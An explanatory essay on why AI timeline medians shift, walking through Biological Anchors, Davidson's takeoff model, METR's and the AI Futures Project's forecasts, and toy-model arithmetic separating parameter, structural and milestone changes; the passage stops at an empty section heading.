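# Why AI timeline medians move: changed numbers, changed models and changed milestones

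## How a timeline model produces a median, and the three ways to change it

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a milestone, meaning some named level of ability or impact on the world. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over dates. People quote its median arrival date, the date by which forecasters put the chance that AI has reached the milestone at 50%. Since 2020, the most discussed medians have come from quantitative models, which their builders keep revising.

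In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That spring, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, moved one of his medians from late 2029 to mid 2028. Both forecasts are about AI taking over the work of building AI, but their dates are about four years apart. The dates alone aren't enough to tell whether one forecaster had information the other lacked, whether they used different models, or whether they were forecasting different events.

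A single group's median can also move largely because the group changed its model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had in April 2025. The group explained that improvements to its modelling had shifted its views more than new evidence had.

### Effective compute and the compute requirement

Most of these models share a basic structure built on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. Modellers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, and better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer steps. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 revision of an earlier model, gives an example. Training an AI to a given level in 2024 took about a tenth as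 much physical computation as it had in 2022, so a 2024 training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses effective compute as C × A, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier.

"More efficient" here means needing less computation to reach the same capability, so measuring efficiency requires first choosing a measure of capability, as the AI Futures Project pointed out in a 2026 update. The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute determines how capable a system is.

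The compute requirement is the effective compute a model assumes is needed to reach the milestone. Nobody can observe it in advance, so each model needs a proxy. One proxy is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate (50% in METR's best-known version). The AI Futures Project guesses what horizon its milestone requires, then extrapolates the relation between horizon and effective compute to that point. In 2026 it added two other ways to estimate the requirement for the same milestone. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously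 favoured what they already believed.

### The Biological Anchors design

Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for timeline models. Its milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra described this more concretely as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. As a proxy for the arrival date, she used the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. She acknowledged that transformative AI could arrive before that date if a collection of specialised systems did the job, or after it if training data were scarce.

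In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) expressed the requirement as the amount of computation needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She weighted six hypotheses, each tied to a biological quantity. The weights below are from her report, and the medians are from Epoch AI's summary of it, *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
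|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, learning from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
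| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback over months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis allows | – | 10% |

"Horizon" in this table has nothing to do with METR's time horizon, although the two are easy to mix up. Cotra's effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. It enters her formula for the neural network hypotheses as a plain multiplier:

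$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the model performs to process what a human would process in one second. H is the effective horizon length, P is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), and K P^α is the number of data points a network of that size needs. Cotra thought H could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

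Hypotheses that require less compute than the medium-horizon hypothesis have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon hypothesis has the next 30%. The median of the whole distribution therefore falls near that hypothesis's own median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about eleven and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

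Cotra also projected how much computation developers could afford, using separate trends for spending, hardware price and algorithms. By Epoch AI's account, she assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends make effective compute grow about 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year until one of them reaches its limit.

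Later modellers kept this structure. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* has the same four parts, with investment, hardware and algorithms on one side and a requirement on the other. However, it derives the requirement from how neural networks scale rather than from brains.

### The core equation

Write E(t) for the effective compute of the largest affordable training run at time t, and R(M) for the requirement of milestone M. Arrival is the date T at which E(T) = R(M). If effective compute starts at E₀ in year t₀ and grows steadily by g orders of magnitude a year, then

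$$T = t_0 + \frac{\log_{10}(R/E_0)}{g}$$

The top of the fraction is the distance left to cover, in orders of magnitude, and the bottom is the speed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, calls the calculation "simple division", which is fair once you have the numbers. Because g is in logarithmic units, the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms can be added together.

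A toy model with round numbers will make the effect of later changes easy to see. It starts in 2020 with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Both figures come from Astral Codex Ten. The logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, so

$$T = 2020 + \frac{12}{0.556} \approx 2041.6$$

This toy model is for teaching, not forecasting. Its median differs from that of Biological Anchors, which was about 2050, mostly because it uses a different growth rate. With 2.5-fold growth, in line with Cotra's trends after 2025, the toy model gives almost exactly 2050. Some of that agreement is luck, because Cotra expected a burst of spending before 2025 and ceilings later, and the toy model includes neither.

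### From one date to a distribution

With fixed inputs, the toy model gives a single date, so we need uncertain inputs to get a median. Suppose the gap could be 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 orders of magnitude, all equally likely. The arrival dates are then 2030.8, 2036.2, 2041.6, 2047.0 and 2052.4, and the median is the middle one, 2041.6.

Real models do this with thousands of draws. The AI Futures Project runs Monte Carlo simulations, in which the computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from the range the forecaster thinks plausible, runs the model forward, records the arrival date and starts again. The results form the distribution, and the median is the date by which half of all runs have reached the milestone. Runs that never reach it still count in the total. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" likewise pushes the median later, even though those cases have no date.

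A forecast's spread depends on which inputs its author allows to vary. Cotra told Filan that her distribution for the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. At the toy model's pace, that uncertainty alone spreads the forecast over about forty years. But she used single values for her growth trends. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that this made the model overconfident. His objection is reasonable, because a model that holds the pace of algorithmic progress fixed can't show how much its output depends on that pace.

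When several inputs are uncertain, the median of the simulated dates can differ from the date that comes from setting every input to its own median. The AI Futures Project reports both kinds of figure. Forecasters also sometimes adjust the computed median before publishing it. The computed median of Biological Anchors was 2052, but Cotra published 2050 because a round number suggested less precision.

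### Three kinds of change

In this notation a published median can move in three ways.

A parameter change gives R, E₀ or g a new value and leaves the equations and the milestone alone, so anyone could get the new median by entering different values in the old model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a clear example. The Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' forecasts for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and kept her distribution for the requirement. The median moved from 2050 to about 2090. This date came from combining her model with their inputs, and was nobody's considered view. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance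 by 2070, while the combination implied about 35%.

A structural change alters the equations, most often the one for how E grows. The toy model assumes that the growth rate is constant. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, dropped that assumption. In his 2023 model, AI systems that fall short of the milestone already automate part of the research on hardware and software, so the growth rate depends on how much effective compute there is:

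$$\frac{d\log_{10}E}{dt} = g \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\log_{10}E}{dt} = g(E)$$

E then reaches the same R sooner, even if today's growth rate is unchanged. The test for a structural change is whether the new median depends on an equation or input that the old model lacked. Here it does, because no single value of g in the toy model can make progress speed up as AI improves.

Milestone redefinition means a new M. The requirement R(M) usually changes too, which can be confusing because R also changes when a forecaster revises an estimate for the old milestone. Readers can distinguish the two cases by asking whether one milestone could be reached before the other. If it could, the forecasts have different targets, whether or not the model also changed. Definitions can make a large difference even when there is no model. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose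 median was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions, and perhaps how little thought the respondents had given them, rather than a revision of anyone's view of AI progress.

Comparing growth rates between forecasts makes little sense if they predict different events, so the milestone is the first thing to check. The two dates from early 2026 are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's median was for the Automated Coder, AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's date was for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. A company could have an Automated Coder while people still chose which experiments to run, and the AI Futures Project's model treats the automation of that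 judgment as a later stage. The equations also differ, with 8 parameters in METR's model and 33 in the AI Futures Model. So the four years between the two dates don't measure how much METR and Kokotajlo disagree about the pace of AI. Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 to mid 2028 is easier to interpret because both medians were for the Automated Coder.

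## Changed numbers in an unchanged model

When a forecaster changes a parameter but keeps the equations, the equations determine how far the date moves. In the toy model, the arrival date is T = t₀ + D/g, where D is the gap in orders of magnitude and g is the growth rate. Revising the gap affects the date quite differently from revising the growth rate.

### What each number is worth

Differentiating the formula gives the effect of a small change in each:

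$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial D} = \frac{1}{g}, \qquad \frac{\partial T}{\partial g} = -\frac{D}{g^2} = -\frac{T - t_0}{g}$$

The first derivative means that one more order of magnitude in the requirement delays arrival by 1/g years, and one more in the starting level brings it forward by the same amount. At the toy model's 3.6-fold annual growth, 1/g is 1.8 years. A tenfold error in the requirement shifts arrival by 1.8 years whether the gap to the milestone is three orders of magnitude or eighteen.

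Cotra made a correction of this sort in 2022, when she concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as her report assumed. She treated this as a one-time increase in the starting point and left the later trend unchanged. In the toy model, that would bring the date forward by a little under 1.8 years.

Changing the growth rate from g to g′, both in orders of magnitude a year, multiplies the remaining wait by g/g′. Growth that is 10% faster therefore shortens the wait by about 9%. That is about two years when the milestone is 21.6 years off, but only about a month when it is one year off.

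Larger changes show the same pattern. Suppose annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, a later estimate based on data up to 2025. The milestone then arrives 2.5 years sooner if the gap is three orders of magnitude, 9.9 years sooner if it is twelve, and 14.9 years sooner if it is eighteen. A forecast of a distant milestone therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, and the exact size of the requirement matters more as the milestone gets closer.

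Growth is a sum of parts, so an error in one part can move the date a long way. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model while trying to change as few parameters as possible. He lowered the computation needed relative to a human brain, sped up algorithmic progress, and changed the weights on some of the biological hypotheses. These are all parameter changes, because the probability weights are also numbers in the model.

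In his aggressive version, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1 to 1.3 years. Doubling every 1.15 years adds 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.12 for doubling every two and a half years, which is in the middle of Cotra's range. In the toy model with 2.5-fold growth, replacing the slower rate with the faster one moves the date from 2050 to about 2042, with spending, hardware and the requirement unchanged.

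Astral Codex Ten is only partly right to conclude from this kind of arithmetic that Cotra's choice among biological anchors mattered little next to her growth rates. Going from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold growth has the same effect on the toy model as lowering its requirement by five and a half orders of magnitude. But the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses are five orders of magnitude apart, so at 3.6-fold growth, moving all the weight from one to the other would shift the model's date by nine years.

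Astral Codex Ten also makes the better argument, that the high and low anchors roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Dropping extreme hypotheses on both sides had little effect on Cotra's median, but shifting the whole distribution would still move it.

### Two changes at once

Revisions rarely come singly. Suppose a forecaster adopts the faster growth rate and also decides that the milestone needs four orders of magnitude less effective compute. The toy model gives these dates:

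| Annual growth | Gap of 12 orders of magnitude | Gap of 8 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2041.6 | 2034.4 |
| 10.7-fold | 2031.7 | 2027.8 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by 9.9 years, and the lower requirement alone by 7.2. Those add up to 17.1 years, but making both changes brings the date forward by only 13.8.

The missing 3.3 years come from an overlap. At the old pace, effective compute took 7.2 years to cover the last four orders of magnitude. At the new pace it takes 3.9, so removing them saves only 3.9. The overlap appears from the other side too. If the forecaster cuts the requirement first, a shorter wait remains for faster growth to compress, and the growth change saves 6.6 years rather than 9.9. For a cut of ΔD orders of magnitude, the general expression is

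$$\text{overlap} = \Delta D\left(\frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{g'}\right)$$

The statement "the growth revision was worth ten years" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a requirement. In this example the revision was worth 9.9 years or 6.6, depending on which change the forecaster enters first. Averaging over the two orders gives 8.3 years for growth and 5.5 for the requirement. These add up to the right total, but the averaging is a bookkeeping convention. A forecaster explaining a real revision would do better to publish all four dates.

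The same dependence lay behind a disagreement over the superforecaster exercise, in which new growth inputs moved Cotra's median from 2050 to about 2090. One critic argued online that the exercise had left out the most important input, the compute requirement. Replacing only Cotra's requirement distribution with one the critic found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. The reply was that both sides could be right. The superforecasters' inputs delayed the median by forty years under Cotra's requirement, but they might hardly matter under the critic's low one, because effective compute was already close to meeting it.

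Another participant thought this conceded too much, because the superforecasters expected so little growth in spending that their inputs would noticeably delay even the critic's date. The formula supports that objection, because a small gap limits the delay from slow growth but can't eliminate it if growth nearly stops.

### When one finding points both ways

The direction of each change so far has been obvious, but sometimes it depends on how the model uses the number, as it did with a 2022 result about training language models.

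A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger network on less data or a smaller one on more. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to find the best split. Cotra's report assumed, based largely on 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues, that the data a network needs grows as the 0.8 power of its number of parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, a finding known as the Chinchilla result after the model they trained.

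In Cotra's formula, training FLOP = F × H × K P^α, the finding raises α from 0.8 to 1. Suppose the old and new laws give the same data requirement for some existing network, so that only the exponent changes the result. For a network 100 times larger, the new law gives a data requirement 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times the old one. That adds 0.4 orders of magnitude to the training requirement, which delays the toy model's date by about nine months at 3.6-fold annual growth.

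Cotra drew the same conclusion about direction. In her 2022 update, she explained that her method set the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data it would need. Chinchilla implied that a network of that size would need more data, and therefore more computation.

A reader replied under the post that this had to be backwards. The old training recipe still worked as well as before, and developers could ignore the new, cheaper option, so the reader asked how the discovery could make AI arrive later.

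A second commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the target is a network of a given size, trained with the right amount of data for that size, the new law makes it more expensive. If the target is a given level of performance, a better split between size and data reaches it with less computation:

| What the model holds fixed | What Chinchilla changes | Effect on the date |
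|---|---|---|
| Network size | More data for the same network | Later |
| Performance | Less computation for the same performance | Earlier |

The first reader accepted the logic but questioned the assumption of a fixed, brain-sized network. To this reader, brains already seemed to learn according to different scaling laws from artificial networks, and a future architecture might follow different ones again. It seemed odd to trust the brain comparison so much that more efficient training became a reason to expect a longer wait.

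Another commenter gave a biological reason for doubting the fixed size. An animal can get more data only by living longer or by taking in more each second, and both have disadvantages. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger to make up for scarce data. If so, a much smaller artificial network with plenty of data might do the same work. Others were unconvinced. They said that a smaller network trained for longer can use about the same total computation, and that a larger one learns more from each example, which matters if good data is scarce.

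The objection is right about engineering, since a new training option can't raise the minimum compute needed to reach a given performance. Cotra's update was still consistent with her model, which uses the brain-sized network as a proxy for a performance level that nobody knows how to specify. If she had underestimated the compute needed to train such a network properly, her estimate needed to rise. The disagreement is over whether a brain-sized network trained the old way would have been good enough, and the Chinchilla experiments didn't settle that.

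### A parameter that bends the trend

Larger models contain numbers that the toy model lacks. One is the AI Futures Model's "doubling difficulty growth factor", which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less, the same or more effective compute than the one before. According to METR, changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified version in calendar time shows why it is so powerful. Let the next doubling take τ months and each later doubling take d times as long as the one before it. Then N doublings take

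$$\tau\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{N-1}) = \tau\,\frac{1-d^N}{1-d}$$

With d = 1 this is Nτ, the wait under ordinary exponential growth. If, for illustration, τ is 4 months and the milestone is twelve doublings away, the wait is 4 years at d = 1, 2.4 years at d = 0.9 and 7.1 years at d = 1.1, because small differences in d compound over many doublings. When d is below 1, the wait stays below a fixed limit however many doublings the milestone requires, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. With τ = 4 months and d = 0.9, that date is 40 months away.

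Few people would claim to know d to within 0.1. According to METR's note, time horizon is probably too poorly defined to pin d down, and rough estimates of more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, are preferable. The note's simpler model leaves d out and instead assumes that algorithmic efficiency, which was improving about fivefold a year in January 2026, responds to research effort and compute.

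METR then tested the simpler model by setting one parameter at a time to different values, drawing the others at random from their assumed ranges, and recording the median date for 99% automation of AI research. The median depended mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work.

Even so, a pessimistic value for only one of the two parameters had a limited effect. Setting the first close to the top of its range gave a median of 2034. Slow automation alone gave 2036 only if efficiency had to improve about 37-fold for automation to rise from 50% to 73% of tasks. METR concluded that dates beyond 2036 would need pessimistic values for both.

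Changing the relative weight of labour and compute in research made little difference. In this model both inputs grow quickly, labour through automation and compute through investment, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't slow research much. The weighting would probably matter far more in a model where one of them stopped growing.

### The April 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's update of April 2026 is about as close to a pure parameter change as published revisions get. The group kept the model it had released in December, kept the Automated Coder as its milestone, and changed the inputs. It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon measurements and added results for three newly evaluated models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland then revised their own estimates:

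| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 → 4 months | 5.5 → 4.5 months |
| Time horizon required, at 80% success | 3 years → 1 year | No change listed |
| Automated Coder median | Late 2029 → mid 2028 | Early 2032 → mid 2030 |

The group also made smaller changes, such as raising its estimate of present coding uplift to account for the time that had passed. Its next update, which the AI Futures Project published on August 16, 2026, introduced new forecasting methods as well as new numbers, so it is harder to interpret as a parameter change.

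In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December model, Kokotajlo had already noted a recent doubling time of about four months. He suspected it wouldn't last, because AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and he expected that expansion to slow once it made up most of their training computation. He also wrote that he would shorten his timelines if the trend kept its pace, and over the next few months it did. His revision is more convincing than one explained only afterwards, though a few months of data can't rule out the slowdown he expected.

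The change in the required horizon has weaker support. Kokotajlo cut it because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a judgement about what the milestone demands and not a measurement. (Whether such a cut really amounts to a change of milestone is a separate dispute.)

A simple exponential gives a rough estimate of how much time the cut saved. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings. At four months per doubling, removing them saves about six months. At the old pace of 5.5 months per doubling, it would have saved almost nine. The difference reflects the same overlap as in the toy model.

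The new doubling time accounts for more of the move. For Kokotajlo, it cuts the time needed for a given number of doublings by 27%. In April 2026 his old median was about three and a half years away, so the faster pace brings it nearly a year closer. Adding the six months from the lower requirement gives about a year and a half, close to the actual change.

Lifland cut his doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did and lists no change to his requirement, yet his median moved slightly further, partly because his milestone was further off. An 18% reduction in a wait of nearly six years is about a year. The rest of his revision, more than six months, comes from the new data and from everything in the full model that a simple exponential omits.

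Several of those omissions matter, and they don't all shift the date in the same direction. In the full model, time horizon depends on effective compute, not directly on the date. The present doubling time helps determine how much extra effective compute each doubling takes, so if it is shorter, less effective compute is needed to reach the milestone. If effective compute grew steadily, this would give the same date as the simple exponential. But the model's builders expect growth in compute and in the research workforce to slow. The last orders of magnitude of effective compute before the milestone may therefore take the longest, in which case removing them saves more time than the simple calculation suggests.

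Kokotajlo described two runs in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that used a purely exponential horizon trend and differed only in its doubling time. The Automated Coder arrived in 2034 with a doubling time of 5.5 months, and in 2030 with a doubling time of about four months. Shortening the wait in proportion to the doubling time would have given about 2032.

Other parts of the model make the last doublings before the milestone faster. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, in which later doublings need less effective compute than earlier ones, and the model also lets AI speed up research before the milestone. Lowering the required horizon then removes doublings that would have been quick anyway. In the twelve-doubling example with d = 0.9, the last 1.58 doublings take about two months rather than six. Kokotajlo's cut therefore probably moved the full model's forecast by less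 than six months, although the input slowdowns make it hard to be sure. The group's update lists the changes but not how many months each contributed.

Changing one of these numbers while holding the other fixed is also a problem. After describing his exponential runs, Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the required horizon fixed, because a different slope changed how he interpreted horizon lengths in general. He was already very unsure of the requirement, and wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be a hundred years. Those values differ by a factor of 1,200, or just over ten doublings. In a simple exponential with a doubling time of four months, going from one to the other takes only about three and a half years.

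## Added mechanisms: feedback from AI-accelerated research

Biological Anchors has no equation for AI helping to build better AI. Cotra's trends don't depend on what AI can already do, so algorithms in 2045 improve at the same rate whether AI systems do half of all research by then or none.

That omission matters if AI becomes useful for research well before it reaches the milestone. To work out how much it matters, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (2023), in which effective compute grows faster as AI improves.

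### From effective compute to automated tasks

Davidson's model measures AI's progress toward the milestone by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. A task counts as automated once developers have trained an AI that can do it and have enough computing power to run that AI in place of everyone who does the task now. In his simulations, a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely slows automation.

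His milestone is AI that could automate 100% of these tasks. His best guess is that training it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times the figure he takes from Cotra, because he thinks doing all cognitive work is harder than transforming the economy. He guesses that training AI able to do 20% of the tasks would take 10^32 FLOP. He calls the difference between the two the "effective FLOP gap". His guesses put it at four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight is possible.

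He had little direct evidence for the size of this gap, so he used several indirect kinds. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. If two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, the gap is about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a gap nearer two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 points, which he thought enough to span the range. He also noted that companies may find it hard to use AI for only part of a job. They might then automate little until AI can do nearly everything, which would make the gap small.

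If the requirement for 100% stays at 10^36, a wider gap counterintuitively makes the date earlier, because AI reaches 20% with less compute and starts helping sooner.

### Combining human and AI research

The next step is to work out how much research people and AI do together. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* introduces this with a simplified formula for software:

$$I_S = L_S^{\,1-f}\, C_S^{\,f}$$

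I_S is the year's total input to software research, L_S is the number of human researchers, C_S is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. At f = 0 only people count, and at f = 1 only AI does. The growth rates combine in the same proportions:

$$g(I_S) = (1-f)\,g(L_S) + f\,g(C_S)$$

Suppose C_S grows at 100% a year, which means about 2.7-fold because Davidson compounds continuously. When AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, it adds 25 percentage points a year to the growth of research input. He expects rising human effort alone to add the same amount, so before this point AI adds less growth than human effort does.

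Hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, and so does the wider economy:

$$I_H = K_H^{\,\alpha}\, L_H^{(1-\alpha)(1-f)}\, C_H^{(1-\alpha)f} \qquad\quad Y = K_g^{\,0.5}\, L_g^{\,0.5(1-f)}\, C_g^{\,0.5f}$$

I_H is the input to hardware research, Y is gross world product, and K is physical capital. L and C are again human labour and effective compute, with the subscript H for hardware research and g for the production of goods and services. Davidson sets the exponent α, the weight of physical capital in hardware research, at 0.3. The model includes gross world product because a richer world buys more chips.

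These formulas are too generous to AI. With f at only 0.1, unlimited compute would still produce unlimited research. The full model therefore uses what economists call constant-elasticity-of-substitution functions, in which plenty of work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. A parameter ρ controls how strong this bottleneck is. If AI has automated a share x of tasks and can do as much of them as anyone wants, research input rises by at most

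$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^{\,1 + 1/(-\rho)}}$$

Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. When AI automates half the tasks, people can move to the other half and double their output there. Abundant automated work can raise research input by up to another factor of four, for a maximum of eight times the original. Automating 20% of tasks can't double research input, so most of the acceleration comes late in the automation process.

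### Ideas that get harder to find

More research input doesn't bring a proportional amount of progress. For this step Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics. Progress in such a model depends on research effort, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last:

$$S \propto R^{\,r}, \qquad R = \int I_S^{\,\lambda}\,dt$$

S is software efficiency, the algorithmic multiplier in effective compute. R is all the research input to date, and r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate effort or get in each other's way. Economists often describe the same relationship with a parameter φ, the effect of past discoveries on current research productivity, where r = 1/(1 − φ).

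Estimating r means dividing output growth by growth in cumulative input. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, computation per dollar grew at 28% a year while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%, which gives r = 5.2 for hardware. The data for software are much worse. The computation needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition benchmark fell at 52% a year, while a rough, salary-adjusted count of computer vision researchers grew at 20%, which gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra's view that progress would be slower on something nobody had done before. With r = 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.7 times as much research as the one before.

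The value of r also determines whether software progress could accelerate itself. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input is proportional to S, so better software means more research. With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. At r = 1.25, the doublings get about 13% shorter each time. At 0.8, the bottom of Davidson's range, they get about 19% longer. Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in discussions of an "intelligence explosion". It matters less for a median arrival date, which depends on the milder acceleration beforehand, because AI does all the research only once it has more or less reached the milestone.

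### Investment once AI looks valuable

In Davidson's model, AI's abilities also affect spending. When AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a period he calls "wake up" begins, in which companies and governments realize how much money AI could make them. The share of the world's AI computing power used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years. Funding for hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 4%, and funding for software research at 25% instead of 20%.

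At each time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and so how much research people and AI produce together. That research improves software and hardware for the next step, and economic growth adds to the money available for chips.

### The medians of 2043 and 2040

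Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from his ranges. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Biological Anchors. He used Cotra's distribution for the requirement, except for the extra order of magnitude and a smaller chance that it exceeds all the computation in evolution.

AI-accelerated research doesn't account for all ten years. In a comparison using best-guess inputs, Davidson estimates that early AI systems bring the date forward by about six years, by speeding up research and economic growth, and that faster growth in training budgets brings it forward by about two more. Other changes delay it, so the net shift in this comparison is six years, from 2050 to 2044. Part of the spending effect is arguably also a parameter change, because Davidson set a higher ceiling on training budgets than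 Cotra did.

People also quote 2040 as the model's date, which most likely comes from a single run with every input at its best-guess value. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website with a "playground" where anyone can do such a run, separate from the 10,000-run analysis. The best-guess run gives 2044 in Davidson's comparison, but that version doesn't let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained AI more time to think. He finds that including this option brings the date forward by about five years, to around 2040. The median of 2043 is later because AI is much harder to build in many of the 10,000 runs. More than a tenth of the runs don't reach the milestone before 2100.

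The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives another median, 2045, probably from a different version of the simulations. Later reruns of the model with newer data use 2040 as their baseline, so comparing their results with 2043 overstates the change by three years.

### GATE and investment as a choice

Davidson chooses when investment surges in his model. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, the timing depends on the choices of an imaginary planner. The planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and ordinary capital, so as to maximize the value of consumption over time. If the planner expects large gains from automation, it invests before they arrive. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

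The planner doesn't build everything at once because rapidly expanding chips and other capital carries adjustment costs, and research has diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the model relies heavily on semi-endogenous growth, as Davidson's does. Users can also turn on uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, which should make investment more cautious, or have the planner undervalue research that mostly benefits others.

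With its parameters at their medians, GATE gives 2034. The nine-year difference from Davidson's 2043 doesn't isolate the planner's effect, because Epoch chose its inputs about two years after Davidson chose his. The basic version of GATE also gives the planner perfect foresight, which real investors lack. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying broad patterns and calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The 2034 date is the model's output for one set of inputs, so it deserves less weight than a forecast adjusted for the model's known faults.

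### What feedback is worth in the toy model

The toy model makes it easier to see what feedback does to a date. Suppose that over the last four orders of magnitude before the milestone, AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster, with no diminishing returns. Write g for total growth in orders of magnitude a year and a for the part that comes from algorithms. Speeding up that part tenfold adds 9a to the growth rate, so the saving is

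$$4\left(\frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{g + 9a}\right)$$

In the slower version of the toy model, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms account for a factor of 1.3 in that growth, feedback shortens the last four orders of magnitude from 7.2 years to 2.5 and moves the date from 2041.6 to 2036.9.

In the faster version, with 10.7-fold growth and algorithms contributing 3-fold, feedback makes effective compute grow about five times faster over the final stretch, compared with less than three times in the slower version. Yet it saves only about 3.1 years, because that stretch would have taken just 3.9 years without feedback. If algorithms contributed only 1.3-fold of the 10.7, feedback would save 1.9 years.

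How far a mechanism moves the median therefore depends on the model's other inputs, and on whether the forecaster adds it before or after raising the growth rate.

### Why more structure can mean a later date

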